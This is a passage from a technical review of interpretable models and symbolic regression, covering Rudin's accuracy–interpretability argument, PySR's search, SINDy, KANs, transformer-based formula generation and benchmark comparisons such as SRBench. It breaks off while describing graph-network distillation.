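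A large Rashomon set also makes it risky to read a model as a description of the world. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the share of available credit that people were using raised the error measure of a logistic regression, a kind of linear model, by 23 per cent, but made no difference to the additive model. Someone who read only the logistic regression would conclude that this input is essential for predicting who repays, even though the additive model was about as accurate without relying on it.

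Breiman made the same point against statisticians who treat one well-fitting equation as a description of how nature works. Rudin agrees and recommends studying causes with other methods, such as comparing people who are nearly identical except for one factor.

### Where the argument weakens

Rudin limits the claim mainly to noisy problems with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages, debts and earlier offences. In object recognition, by contrast, the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so noise doesn't hide a simple model's errors. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language.

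Pixels are not meaningful inputs either, so a model has to build useful features from thousands of them before it can apply a short rule. Rudin describes networks that do this in a partly readable way. To identify a bird, they compare parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. People can see which parts matched and how much each match counted, but only the final addition is simple, because the similarity scores still depend on a deep network.

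Noise does not reliably separate the two groups of problems. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little noise, on which almost any method does well because the digits look very different. But on the digits in Breiman's table, the single tree made almost three times as many errors as the forest.

Language is a harder case for the theory. Rudin counts it among the problems without noise, but predicting the next word is noisy, since many different words could follow the same text. Yet large networks do this far better than any short formula found so far. Noise reduces the accuracy lost each time a simple model disagrees with the best model, but a simple model that disagrees very often still loses a lot of accuracy overall.

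The debate over how widely Rudin's claim applies began before Rudin made it. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), responded to Breiman's paper in 2001. In Hoadley's experience, a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights, and making the scorecard more complex never improved it. Breiman replied that recent developments showed this to be an exception. Rudin quotes the exchange and says Hoadley's experience is the norm.

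A few favourable examples can't settle that disagreement, and both sides have reason to select them. Rudin points out that machine learning journals and conferences tend to reject papers that report small improvements. Researchers therefore choose data sets on which their new method wins and tune the older methods less carefully, which exaggerates the differences. But Rudin's own examples come mostly from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where noise is common. Rudin and colleagues also note that researchers had to compile special collections of "hard" tables to find cases where algorithms perform differently, which suggests that such cases exist but are uncommon.

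Gunning and Aha say that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable, whereas Rudin holds that noisy problems generally have no such trade-off. Rudin and colleagues still accept black boxes for some tasks, including those on which a black box is 100 per cent accurate and those for which nobody has a practical way to build a readable model.

But they go too far in saying that knowing only that a problem is noisy is enough to tell, before seeing any data, whether simple and accurate models will exist. Suppose that 20 inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and that the outcome is their product. Knowing any one input reveals nothing about the outcome, so a model that adds up a separate curve for each input can do no better than always predicting the average, which gives an R² of zero. A decision tree that is always right must test all 20 inputs, which takes more than a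 million end points. Flipping a quarter of the outcomes at random makes the problem noisy, but the additive model's R² is still zero and the tree needs just as many end points to recover the rule.

Yet the rule is short. The expression x₁ · x₂ · … · x₂₀ has 39 nodes, and it is right 75 per cent of the time on the noisy data, which is the best any model can do. Someone who tried only additive models and small trees would wrongly conclude that the problem needs a black box.

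## How is a compact symbolic expression found?

The product of 20 inputs in the last example is short but would be very hard to find. A formula that leaves out even one input does no better than always predicting the average. Someone who built up the product one factor at a time would therefore see no improvement until they added the last factor.

Most data give a search more guidance than this. Symbolic regression has to find both the form of a formula and its constants. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, state it as an optimisation problem:

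f* = the f in F with the smallest L(y, f(x))

F is the set of all formulas that can be built from the chosen variables, constants and operators, and L measures the error between a formula's predictions and the outcomes y.

Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that the usual training methods don't work on the form of a formula. A program can adjust a constant in small steps, calculating which direction reduces the error, but it can't move in small steps from one operator to another, such as from + to sin. Minimising the error is also not enough, because a polynomial with N constants can fit any N points exactly, including their noise, and then predict badly between them. Programs therefore also limit or penalise the size of a formula.

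### How many formulas there are

Suppose the building blocks are five operators that take two inputs (+, −, ×, ÷ and powers), one that takes a single input (1/x), a constant and the variables. The number of possible trees grows like this:

| Nodes | Trees with one variable | Trees with ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 616 |
| 5 | 522 | 70,191 |
| 7 | 16,302 | 10.2 million |
| 9 | 588,562 | 1.67 billion |

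Many of these trees are the same function written differently, such as x + a and a + x. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) listed every formula of up to ten nodes for these building blocks and one variable. Of 5.2 million trees, only 134,234 were distinct functions. Their program, ESR, fits the constants in each distinct function, so it will find any good formula within the size limit unless the fitting goes wrong. A full run to ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time, and Desmond estimates that even far more computing power would add no more than about one node.

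Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard. If a method always found the best formula in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, it could be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems that quickly too. Nobody has found a method that fast for any of them.

The proof turns one of those problems into symbolic regression. The problem is to decide whether given whole numbers, each used as often as we like, can add up to a target. For example, can 6, 10 and 15 make 29? To turn this into a regression, we make a data set with one row, where the inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and the outcome is 29, and allow only addition. A formula with no error exists exactly when the numbers can make the target. Here they can't, but for a target of 31 the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ works. Allowing a free constant doesn't make the problem easier, because we can add a second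 row of zeros, which forces the constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by representing all possible formulas as one graph and relating the search to a known hard problem about graphs.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a program may still find a simple law in seconds. But NP-hardness helps explain why practical programs either restrict the formulas they consider or use a search that may miss the best formula.

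### How PySR searches

PySR, the program mentioned in the first section, imitates natural selection. With the default settings in PySR's *API Reference*, the search goes roughly as follows:

1. Create 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each.
2. Hold a tournament. Pick 15 formulas at random from one population and rank them by error, with a penalty for sizes that are already common. The best one wins 98 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the next best has the same chance, and so on.
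3. Copy the winner and change the copy. Usually this is a mutation, which might add a node, delete one, swap an operator or alter a constant. In 2.6 per cent of cases it is a crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches.
4. Put the new formula into the population in place of an existing one.
5. After many tournaments, simplify the formulas, so that x + x + x becomes 3x, and fit the constants in some of them.
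6. Update the Pareto front, a record of the best formulas found at different sizes. Copy a few formulas from this record and from other populations into each population, then return to step 2.

Suppose the true formula is x₀² + 2.5·cos(x₃). One population might contain x₀² + 1 and 2.5·cos(x₃) − 4, neither of which is close. A crossover that replaces the 1 in the first expression with the branch 2.5·cos(x₃) from the second produces the true formula in one step. About half of mutations are rotations, which rearrange neighbouring operators without adding or removing anything. For example, a rotation turns a + (b × c) into (a + b) × c.

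PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* shows a search on 100 rows with five inputs, where the true formula is x₀² + 2.5382·cos(x₃) − 0.5. The table gives the results with rounded constants, and the score in the last column measures how much each formula improves on the one above it.

| Formula | Nodes | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | – |
| x₀·x₀ | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| x₀·x₀ − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
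| x₀·x₀ + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| x₀·x₀ + 2.46·cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| x₀·x₀ + 2.54·(cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 10 | 0.00 | infinite |

The last formula is the true one, since 2.54 × 0.197 is 0.5. The table also shows why step 5 fits the constants. The error is 1.37 when the cosine's multiplier is 1 and 0.25 when it is 2.46, so a search that scored the eight-node form before fitting the multiplier might discard it.

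Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, found that fitting constants improves predictions but increases running time and formula size. Evolved formulas also tend to accumulate unnecessary parts. To reduce these, Aldeia stores parts of formulas by their outputs, so that the program can replace a large part with a smaller one that behaves almost identically.

An evolutionary search can miss a short formula even when the data are perfect. Desmond describes a test in which ESR and five other programs, including PySR, received 100,000 noise-free points from the standard normal curve. ESR found 0.3989 · 0.6065^(x²), which has seven nodes and is the true curve with rounded constants. Operon, another evolutionary program, found only an 11-node version of the curve, and the other four returned approximations. Desmond, who helped develop ESR, concludes that most programs fail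 even on very simple problems. One data set is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a better formula may exist even if PySR doesn't list one.

### Which formula to choose

The Pareto front usually contains several formulas, and PySR helps users choose by giving each one a score:

scoreⱼ = −log(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

Here j is a formula on the front, j − 1 is the next smaller one, and the loss is the error. The score is high if a few extra nodes reduce the error a lot. Suppose the front contains four formulas:

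| Nodes | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| 11 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The five-node formula has the highest score. It has two more nodes than the formula before it, and each of them divides the error by five on average. The 11-node formula adds six nodes, which together reduce the error by only 10 per cent.

By default, PySR selects only from formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. The cut-off here is 0.027, so the five-node formula qualifies. If the 11-node formula had an error of 0.012, the cut-off would fall to 0.018, and PySR would select the 11-node formula despite its low score.

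Bartlett and colleagues object that the score has little theoretical justification. They prefer to measure description length, which is the amount of information needed to send someone the data by first sending the formula and then the errors it leaves. In Desmond's account, it is

−log(likelihood) + k·log(n) + the cost of the constants

The likelihood is the probability the formula assigns to the data, k is the number of nodes in the formula, and n is the number of different symbols in it. The best formula has the shortest description.

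To apply this to the last two formulas in the table, suppose they use four and six different symbols and their errors follow a bell curve. The longer formula then takes 11·log(6) − 5·log(4) = 12.8 more units to send, before counting its constants. Its smaller error saves about 0.053 units per row of data. With 100 rows, it saves 5.3 units, so the shorter formula is better. With 1,000 rows, it saves 53 units, so the longer formula is better unless its extra constants take more than 40 units to send. PySR's score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the number of rows.

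Like a node count, description length still depends on which operators the user has included.

### How the settings shape the answer

PySR's default operators are +, −, × and ÷, so unless the user adds others, it can't return a cosine. Suppose the true formula is cos(x) and the user allows only arithmetic. On data between −1 and 1, the search can match the cosine to within 0.002 with 1 − 0.5x² + 0.0417x⁴. But this expression has 13 nodes instead of two, and at x = 3 it gives −0.12, whereas the cosine is −0.99.

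The choice of formula also depends on the complexity assigned to each operator. If every node counts as one, sin(x) has a complexity of two and x·x has a complexity of three. In the software that Tan and colleagues built on PySR, a sine counts as three by default, so sin(x) has a complexity of four. If both formulas fit a narrow range of data equally well, the first setting favours sin(x) and the second favours x·x.

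Users can also restrict how operators combine. PySR's *Features and Options* gives the example of allowing only a single constant or variable as an exponent, which permits (x + 3)^5.5 but not 5.5^(x + 3). Rules like this make the search smaller and the results easier to read, but they can exclude the right answer, as this one would have excluded 0.6065^(x²) in Desmond's test. The limit on total size can too, since PySR's default of 30 nodes is too small for the 39-node product of 20 inputs.

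### Choosing from a fixed list of terms

Sparse regression avoids the search over trees by fixing a list of possible terms in advance. The best-known method is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), which finds equations for how a system changes over time. Suppose that a quantity x changes at the rate dx/dt = 2x − 0.5x². The user might supply the terms 1, x, x², x³ and sin(x), and SINDy then fits

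dx/dt = c₁ + c₂x + c₃x² + c₄x³ + c₅sin(x)

while setting as many of the coefficients to zero as it can. If all goes well, it returns c₂ = 2, c₃ = −0.5 and zero for the rest. This is fast because each coefficient only multiplies a known quantity.

SINDy assumes that the right terms are on its list of candidate terms. *Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) points out that SINDy can't combine terms to make new ones, so it can't produce x·sin(x) from a list with only x and sin(x). The standard version also can't adjust a number inside a term, such as the 3 in sin(3x), although a variant called ADAM-SINDy can. Adding every plausible combination makes the list long. A list of all products of up to three factors, including repeats and the constant term, has 20 entries for three variables and 286 for ten.

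### Formulas from pretrained models

PySR starts its search again for each new data set, whereas a pretrained transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, does most of the computation once, in advance. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment* (Otte, Franke and Hutter, 2026) describes RASR, a transformer trained on about 62 million artificial data sets, each made from a known formula. Given a new data set, RASR writes many candidate formulas. An ordinary fitting program then adjusts their constants, and the user gets a Pareto front.

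This approach assumes that the new data resemble the training data. Otte and colleagues argue that earlier transformers did poorly on real data partly because their training inputs came from simple random distributions and the outcomes had no noise. RASR's training inputs are often correlated, like the columns of real tables, and 60 per cent of its training data sets contain noise. But its training formulas have at most 11 variables and use 18 operators, so a problem outside those limits needs a different method or more training.

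They also changed what the transformer learns to do. Earlier transformers mostly learned to reproduce the original formula symbol by symbol, although x + x and 2x are equally good answers. In a second stage of training, RASR writes 128 formulas for each data set and receives a higher reward for those that are short and predict well on rows not used to fit their constants. Otte and colleagues trained three versions with different penalties for formula size, and report that RASR had the best average rank for accuracy on SRBench 2.0, a standard collection of test problems.

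A large language model can also propose formulas, using what it learned from textbooks and papers. The user describes the problem in a prompt, and another program can check the suggestions against the data. This works best if the right formula resembles something people have already written down. *SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) leaves such methods out of its comparison because recent studies found that the models often recall known equations. A high score on famous physics formulas may therefore be weak evidence that a model would do well on an unknown law. Recall is less of a problem for someone with new data, since a formula that predicts new cases well is useful wherever it came from.

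### Networks built from operators

Another approach is to train a neural network whose units are mathematical operations. In an early version, EQL, some units compute a sine, some multiply their inputs and others pass their input on unchanged. If training sets most of the weights to zero, the remaining network can be read as a formula. The weights vary continuously, so gradient descent can improve them, which isn't possible in a search over expression trees.

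Montazerin and colleagues object that EQL allows division only in its last layer and provides no way to extract a compact formula. Their own network, SMILE, has five units in each hidden layer, for sine, multiplication, identity, logarithm and exponential. The multiplication unit raises each of its inputs to a power and multiplies the results:

m = z₁^w₁ · z₂^w₂ · …

Weights of 1 and 1 give z₁·z₂, weights of 1 and −1 give z₁/z₂, and a single weight of 0.5 gives a square root. Training can move gradually between these operations. SMILE then removes the connections that matter least, refits the remaining numbers and rounds them, so that 1.98 might become 2.

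Montazerin and colleagues report that SMILE recovered the exact formula more often than its competitors at the highest noise levels, and that it ran in minutes while the competitors took hours. The researchers also prove that a large enough SMILE network can approximate any continuous function. But the proof relies on SMILE imitating an ordinary neural network, so it gives no reason to expect a short formula.

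### Networks with a curve on every connection

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns the functions as well as the weights. Each connection between two units has its own adjustable curve, usually a spline, and each unit adds up the values that reach it:

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + …

The name comes from a theorem that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. For example, multiplication needs only sums and squares, since x₁·x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²)/2. The theorem guarantees that suitable one-variable functions exist, but they may not be as simple as squares.

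People can plot each curve and try to recognise it. The standard method does this automatically:

1. Sample points from a learned curve, over the range of values that reach it.
2. For each function g on a list, such as sin, exp and the square, find the constants for which a·g(bx + c) + d fits the points best.
3. Replace the curve with the best match.
4. When every curve has a match, combine them into one formula.

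Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, explain that matching each curve separately can go wrong because several functions may fit the same curve almost equally well. For example, 200 − 200·cos(0.1x) is within 0.001 of x² between −1 and 1, so a small change in training could decide which one the program picks. At x = 30, however, the cosine expression gives 398, while x² gives 900.

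Even when an expression closely matches one curve, the small error that remains can also cause large errors later in the network. If the next layer computes e^(10z), overestimating z by 0.1 multiplies that layer's output by about 2.7.

Sometimes the curves don't resemble any named function. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN with a multiplication unit on sin(x)/x. The network predicted accurately, but no short expression matched any of its active curves. This can happen because multiplying one factor by 1 + x² and dividing the other by the same expression leaves the product unchanged but makes both factors unrecognisable. Bagrow and Bongard call the share of active curves that a short expression can match "symbolic fidelity", which was 0 per cent here. This differs from fidelity in the sense of agreement with a network's outputs.

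Several variants from 2026 are meant to fix these problems. Sovrano and colleagues test each candidate function inside the whole network. Their program replaces one curve with the candidate, trains the network briefly, records the error and restores the original. It then keeps the function that gave the lowest error and moves on to the next curve, so each choice takes account of the earlier ones. This is slow, because 30 curves and a list of 15 functions require 450 trials. A faster version attaches every candidate to every connection and, during training, adjusts gates that determine which ones to keep. Sovrano and colleagues report that the slower version reduced the median test error by 99.8 per cent in the best case.

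Bagrow and Bongard's variant, S2KAN, starts each connection with a mixture of named functions and a spline, each behind a gate that training can close. It minimises

½·log(error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n)

where k is the expected number of open gates, n is the number of training rows and β sets how much size counts. Like Desmond's measure, this adds a cost for size to a cost for error. On sin(x)/x, S2KAN's symbolic fidelity was 100 per cent. On real data, Bagrow and Bongard report accuracy close to that of ordinary KANs, often with much smaller networks. If no named function fits, S2KAN can keep the spline, which protects its accuracy but leaves part of the model without a short formula.

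Symbolic-KAN, the variant by Faroughi and colleagues, trains each active unit to apply one named function, chosen from a list, to one weighted sum. The trained network is already a formula, so no curves need to be matched to functions afterwards, but the list has to contain the functions that the problem needs. Faroughi and colleagues report that the method found the correct terms in their tests, but warn that it doesn't fully solve the problem of predicting outside the range of the training data.

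Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that a formula made entirely of named functions can still be too long to read. A KAN with five inputs, five hidden units and one output has 30 curves. If each becomes a·g(bx + c) + d, the whole formula has 319 nodes before simplification, more than ten times PySR's default limit. To get a compact expression, training must also remove most of the connections.

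## How accurate are compact expressions on real data?

Researchers who introduce a new search program usually choose both the test problems and the rival methods, so their results are weak evidence about other data. Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018) tried to correct for this in *Where are we now?* by running four symbolic regression programs and ten standard machine learning methods on the same 94 real prediction problems. Several larger comparisons have followed. All of them measure predictive accuracy, not how closely an expression matches a neural network.

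### Sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets

Billa and colleagues compared only inherently interpretable models. They started with the 450 data sets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and removed the artificial ones because many come from exact physics equations, which would favor programs that search for equations. After further exclusions, they had 137 regression problems, where the outcome is a number, and 79 classification problems with two possible answers.

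PySR, the symbolic regression method in the comparison, could build formulas from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines. It picked at most 12 inputs before each search, and its limit on formula size was tuned for each data set, between 15 and 70 nodes. Every method had up to five minutes on one processor core for its final training, and its score was the median R² over four splits of the data.

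The main comparison was with the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model. It builds its curves by boosting, adding many small decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects some of the remaining error. In this study, an EBM could also include terms for up to two pairs of inputs.

In regression, EBMs had the best average rank. Symbolic regression was in the next group, with an additive neural network called IGANN and a polynomial regression that drops unhelpful terms. Decision trees, ordinary linear models and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, ranked lower.

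However, when Billa and colleagues compared the methods in pairs across 137 data sets, they found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. The two results are compatible because average ranks don't reflect the size of each win, whereas the pairwise test does. If one method's R² is 0.01 higher than another's on three data sets and 0.05 lower on two, it has the better average rank, but its average R² is 0.014 lower. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that EBMs and formulas are equally accurate.

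Billa and colleagues also tested the models on outcomes outside the range they had trained on. With house prices, for example, this would mean training on the cheapest three quarters of the houses and predicting the prices of the rest. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking. A decision tree predicts an average of outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price above the highest one in that data. The ranking doesn't show how much accuracy the leading methods lost.

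The methods' ranking was much less consistent on classification problems. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the others had no stable order. To see whether the type of data could explain the scores, Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the methods' average score from a data set's characteristics. The forest's predictions had an R² of 0.64 for regression problems and only 0.28 for classification problems.

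The tests in which formulas did well on regression did not apply symbolic regression to classification. Re-arrest and loan repayment, two of Rudin's main examples, are both yes-or-no outcomes, so the good regression result doesn't directly support using formulas to predict them.

The classification tests bear on Rudin's argument that Breiman underrated decision trees because CART builds them one question at a time. Billa and colleagues included GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree as a whole. Its trees were much smaller than trees built one question at a time, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. The lower accuracy may be partly due to the size penalty, which required each extra end point to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. The better search made the trees easier to read, but these tests give no sign that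 it made them more accurate.

### Which data suit a short formula

Billa and colleagues sorted the regression data sets into thirds by various characteristics and ranked the methods again within each third.

**Number of rows.** Symbolic regression did very well on the smallest data sets and fell behind on the largest. Billa and colleagues concluded that the rule for choosing a formula from the Pareto front probably favored short formulas too strongly, since the chosen formulas stayed short however many rows there were. More time could also have helped, because PySR has to evaluate every candidate formula on every row, but its R² hardly changed when they gave it 15 minutes instead of five on ten of the large data sets.

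That explanation fits the way PySR scores formulas, which doesn't depend on the number of rows. But Billa and colleagues didn't report results for longer formulas from the same fronts, which would have been a more direct test. Fifteen minutes on one core is also still a short search.

Extra inputs reduced the accuracy of EBMs and decision trees. They had little effect on symbolic regression, which is surprising because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables. Billa and colleagues attribute this to PySR's first step, which reduces a table of 100 inputs to 12 or fewer before the search begins.

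This can only work well if a few inputs carry most of the information. Suppose rents depend on which of 20 districts a flat is in, and the table has a yes-or-no column for each district. If the rents follow no pattern, the formula needs a constant for every district:

rent = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₂₀d₂₀

A formula that encodes 20 rents, one per category, has 79 nodes, which is over the limit of 70. PySR would also already have discarded at least eight of the columns. A person could easily read the same information as a list. Short formulas suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or age, better than long lists of categories.

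Symbolic regression had its clearest advantage over linear models when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome was curved. When a single input was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods scored similarly, so searching for a formula would gain little over fitting a straight line. Every method did worse when cases with similar inputs had very different outcomes.

Semenova and colleagues argue that noise helps simple models catch up with complex ones. Billa and colleagues found that noise reduced accuracy by about the same amount for all their methods except k-nearest neighbours, which lost more. This doesn't refute the argument, because their study included no black boxes whose advantage could shrink. Their measure of noise is also imprecise. They predicted each case's outcome from that of the most similar other case and used the error as the measure. This error is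 high when outcomes are noisy, but also when the true function changes abruptly or the data are sparse.

### How formulas compare with black boxes

Measuring how close a formula comes to a black box in accuracy requires comparing the two directly, not just ranking the formula among readable models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) provide part of that comparison by testing seven kinds of generalized additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every method, using 68,500 training runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

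That claim means only that the more accurate model isn't always the less readable one. A black box could still be more accurate on many individual data sets. Kruschel and colleagues also rated the models' readability, but Billa and colleagues find some of the ratings counter-intuitive, including a low one for decision trees.

The two studies together do not show that formulas do about as well as black boxes. Even if formulas do about as well as EBMs, and EBMs do about as well as black boxes, the small differences can add up. Suppose formulas trail EBMs by 0.01 in R², EBMs trail the best black box by another 0.01, and neither study is large enough to detect a difference of 0.01. Neither comparison would show a significant difference, although the formulas trail the black box by 0.02. The studies also used different data and different versions of the methods.

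A direct comparison exists, but it is older. The 2021 edition of the SRBench test collection, which La Cava and colleagues describe in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), covered 14 symbolic regression methods and seven standard machine learning methods on 252 problems. For 122 of these, the "black-box" problems, the methods had only the data and no known formula to recover. ("Black-box" here describes the problem, not the model.)

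On those 122 problems, the evolutionary program Operon ranked above XGBoost, a widely used boosted decision tree program, and its formulas were far smaller than XGBoost's models. This is the best evidence that a formula from symbolic regression can predict as well as a strong black-box model across many tabular datasets.

The choice of problems weakens this evidence. Aldeia and colleagues point out that about half of the 122 problems are variations on a single family of artificial data sets, the Friedman problems. A method that does well on one of these is likely to do well on the others, so they don't count as 60 independent tests. Billa and colleagues avoided this by excluding artificial data, but they had no black-box model to compare with.

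### Accurate formulas with thousands of nodes

Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo (2026), in *Random Symbolic Boosting*, reran the 2021 comparison with a new method, RSB, and reported the real and artificial problems separately. RSB doesn't evolve its formulas. It works as follows:

1. Start by predicting zero for every case, and calculate the remaining error for each one.
2. Generate a batch of random small expressions, such as x₁·x₃ or sin(x₂).
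3. Find the weights that make the sum of these expressions match the remaining errors as closely as possible, with a penalty for large weights.
4. Add a tenth of that weighted sum to the model, and recalculate the errors.
5. Return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the predictions for a separate set of cases are no longer improving.

RSB came third for accuracy on the 122 problems and first on those with real data. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of XGBoost or LightGBM, another boosting program. It was faster than every method except linear models and a simple neural network.

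The finished model is a symbolic expression, but far from compact. The size of each batch grows with the square root of the number of training rows. With 1,000 rows and the largest setting in the SRBench tests, a batch has about 790 expressions, and 50 rounds produce nearly 40,000. Even the smallest setting produces about 1,600. The penalty in step 3 shrinks the weights but rarely to exactly zero, so almost every expression stays in the formula.

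Ortega and colleagues measured the size of several versions on six real data sets, including ones on concrete strength, the energy used to heat and cool buildings, and house prices. The Ridge penalty shrinks weights, and the Lasso penalty sets many of them to zero. These are the medians for four versions.

| Version of RSB | R² on new data | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, all 200 rounds | 0.973 | 151,800 |
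| Ridge, stopping early | 0.970 | 53,600 |
| Lasso, stopping early | 0.948 | 18,900 |
| Lasso, stopping earlier still | 0.941 | 12,500 |

The most accurate version of RSB is larger than the first section's 10,401-parameter network would be if written out as an expression. The smallest version in the table is more than 400 times PySR's default limit of 30 nodes. In the SRBench comparison, only random forests and AdaBoost, another ensemble of trees, produced larger models than RSB. XGBoost was the only method whose models did not differ significantly in size from RSB's.

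RSB's accuracy is therefore not evidence that compact expressions predict well. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that size is the method's clearest limitation, and they propose simplifying the formulas afterwards. In the table, stopping early removed about two thirds of the nodes and lowered R² by only 0.003, which suggests that the formulas can be shortened somewhat with little loss of accuracy. Further reductions lowered R² more, and none of these versions is nearly small enough for a person to read.

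Ortega and colleagues also tested RSB on 200 classification problems from TALENT, a collection with published results for 31 other methods. RSB ranked 11th on problems with two classes and 13th on those with more. On the two-class problems, it was behind XGBoost and LightGBM but ahead of random forests. Ortega and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair for a new method, but ten methods were more accurate even though RSB could combine about 50,000 random expressions on a table of 1,000 rows.

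The strongest predictors for tables now include pretrained models such as TabPFN, a transformer that was trained on artificial tables and can predict outcomes for a new table without further training. The 2021 SRBench comparison predates TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022, and Billa and colleagues tested no black-box models. Operon's result against XGBoost doesn't show that a short formula can match these newer models. A fair test would run them and a symbolic regression program on the same real data sets, and report the formula's accuracy at several sizes, such as 10, 30 and 100 nodes.

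### The best of 30 runs

Aldeia and colleagues updated SRBench in 2025. They call their edition SRBench 2.0, but Cava Lab's *SRBench* website uses that number for the 2021 edition, so it is safer to identify the editions by year. The 2025 edition includes 25 methods, all of which search for formulas, so it doesn't compare them with black-box models.

Its black-box track has 12 data sets from the earlier 122. Aldeia and colleagues first removed problems that were too easy, such as those where linear regression had an R² above 0.99. They then grouped the rest into 12 clusters by number of rows, number of inputs and the earlier methods' scores, and took one data set from each. Only three of the 12 are Friedman problems. The data sets range from 47 to 31,104 rows.

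Each method ran 30 times on each data set, with up to six hours to choose its settings and one hour to train. For the overall comparison, Aldeia and colleagues kept each method's highest test R² from the 30 runs on each data set. They then plotted the share of data sets on which the method reached each possible value of R², and used the area under that curve as its score. This area equals the average of the method's best R² values, with negative values counted as zero.

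Three evolutionary programs, Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, were among the methods with the largest areas. Most of the leading methods fit the constants in their formulas as a separate step, which supports the reason for doing so in PySR. But no method was best on every data set, and some that did poorly overall were best on a particular one. The most accurate method also did not always find the smallest formula. On one apnoea data set, FFX was the most accurate, but Rils-Rols was only slightly less accurate and found a smaller formula.

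Aldeia and colleagues describe the best of 30 runs as an optimistic measure, which assumes that a user would run the program 30 times. To get the same result, the user would also have to know which of the 30 formulas does best on cases they haven't seen yet.

Suppose every run produces a formula with a true R² of 0.60, but the measured score varies from run to run because each test uses a small sample. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of 30 will average about 0.70. The extra 0.10 is due to chance and won't carry over to new data. Holding out a quarter of the 47-row data set gives only about 12 test rows, so the scores there could vary much more.

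The measure can also put methods in the wrong order, because it rewards inconsistency. In this example, the scores again follow a bell curve.

| Method | Average R² | Standard deviation | Expected best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Erratic | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Someone who runs each method only once should prefer the steady one, even though the erratic one has the better top result out of 30 runs. If some of the erratic method's formulas really are better, a user can benefit by running it many times and choosing a formula using separate validation data. The user should then evaluate only the chosen formula on the test data. Another option is to report a typical result, as Billa and colleagues did with the median of their four splits.

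Good results on general collections may also not carry over to a specialised field. Aldeia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thing and Koksbang, who ran 12 symbolic regression methods on 28 data sets from cosmology and particle astrophysics. Most performed poorly. Thing and Koksbang did not tune the programs for each problem, so better settings might have helped, but many scientists would also first use them untuned. A physicist choosing a program would learn more from tests on similar data than from its average rank on data such as house prices and crime rates.

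## How is a trained network turned into an expression, and when does it work?

The searches in the last two sections fitted formulas to measured data. Symbolic distillation fits them to a trained network, or to one part of it, and a network can supply as many input–output pairs as the search needs. SymTorch, the software by Tan and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. Choose a part of the network, such as a block of layers that takes three numbers and returns three others.
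2. Run the network on sample data, and record what enters that part and what leaves it.
3. Search for a formula for each output. A part with three outputs needs three formulas.
4. Pick formulas from the Pareto fronts and put them in the network in place of the original part.
5. Train the rest of the network a little longer with the formulas fixed, so that it can adjust to their errors.

After step 3, the formulas are a post-hoc explanation of one part of the network. After step 4, they replace that part, so their errors affect the predictions.

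### A network with separate parts

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried to recover physical laws from simulations of moving particles. They used a graph network, which learns two functions. The message function takes the properties of two particles, such as their masses and positions, and returns a list of numbers, the message. The node function takes one particle's properties and the sum of the messages sent to it, and returns its acceleration:

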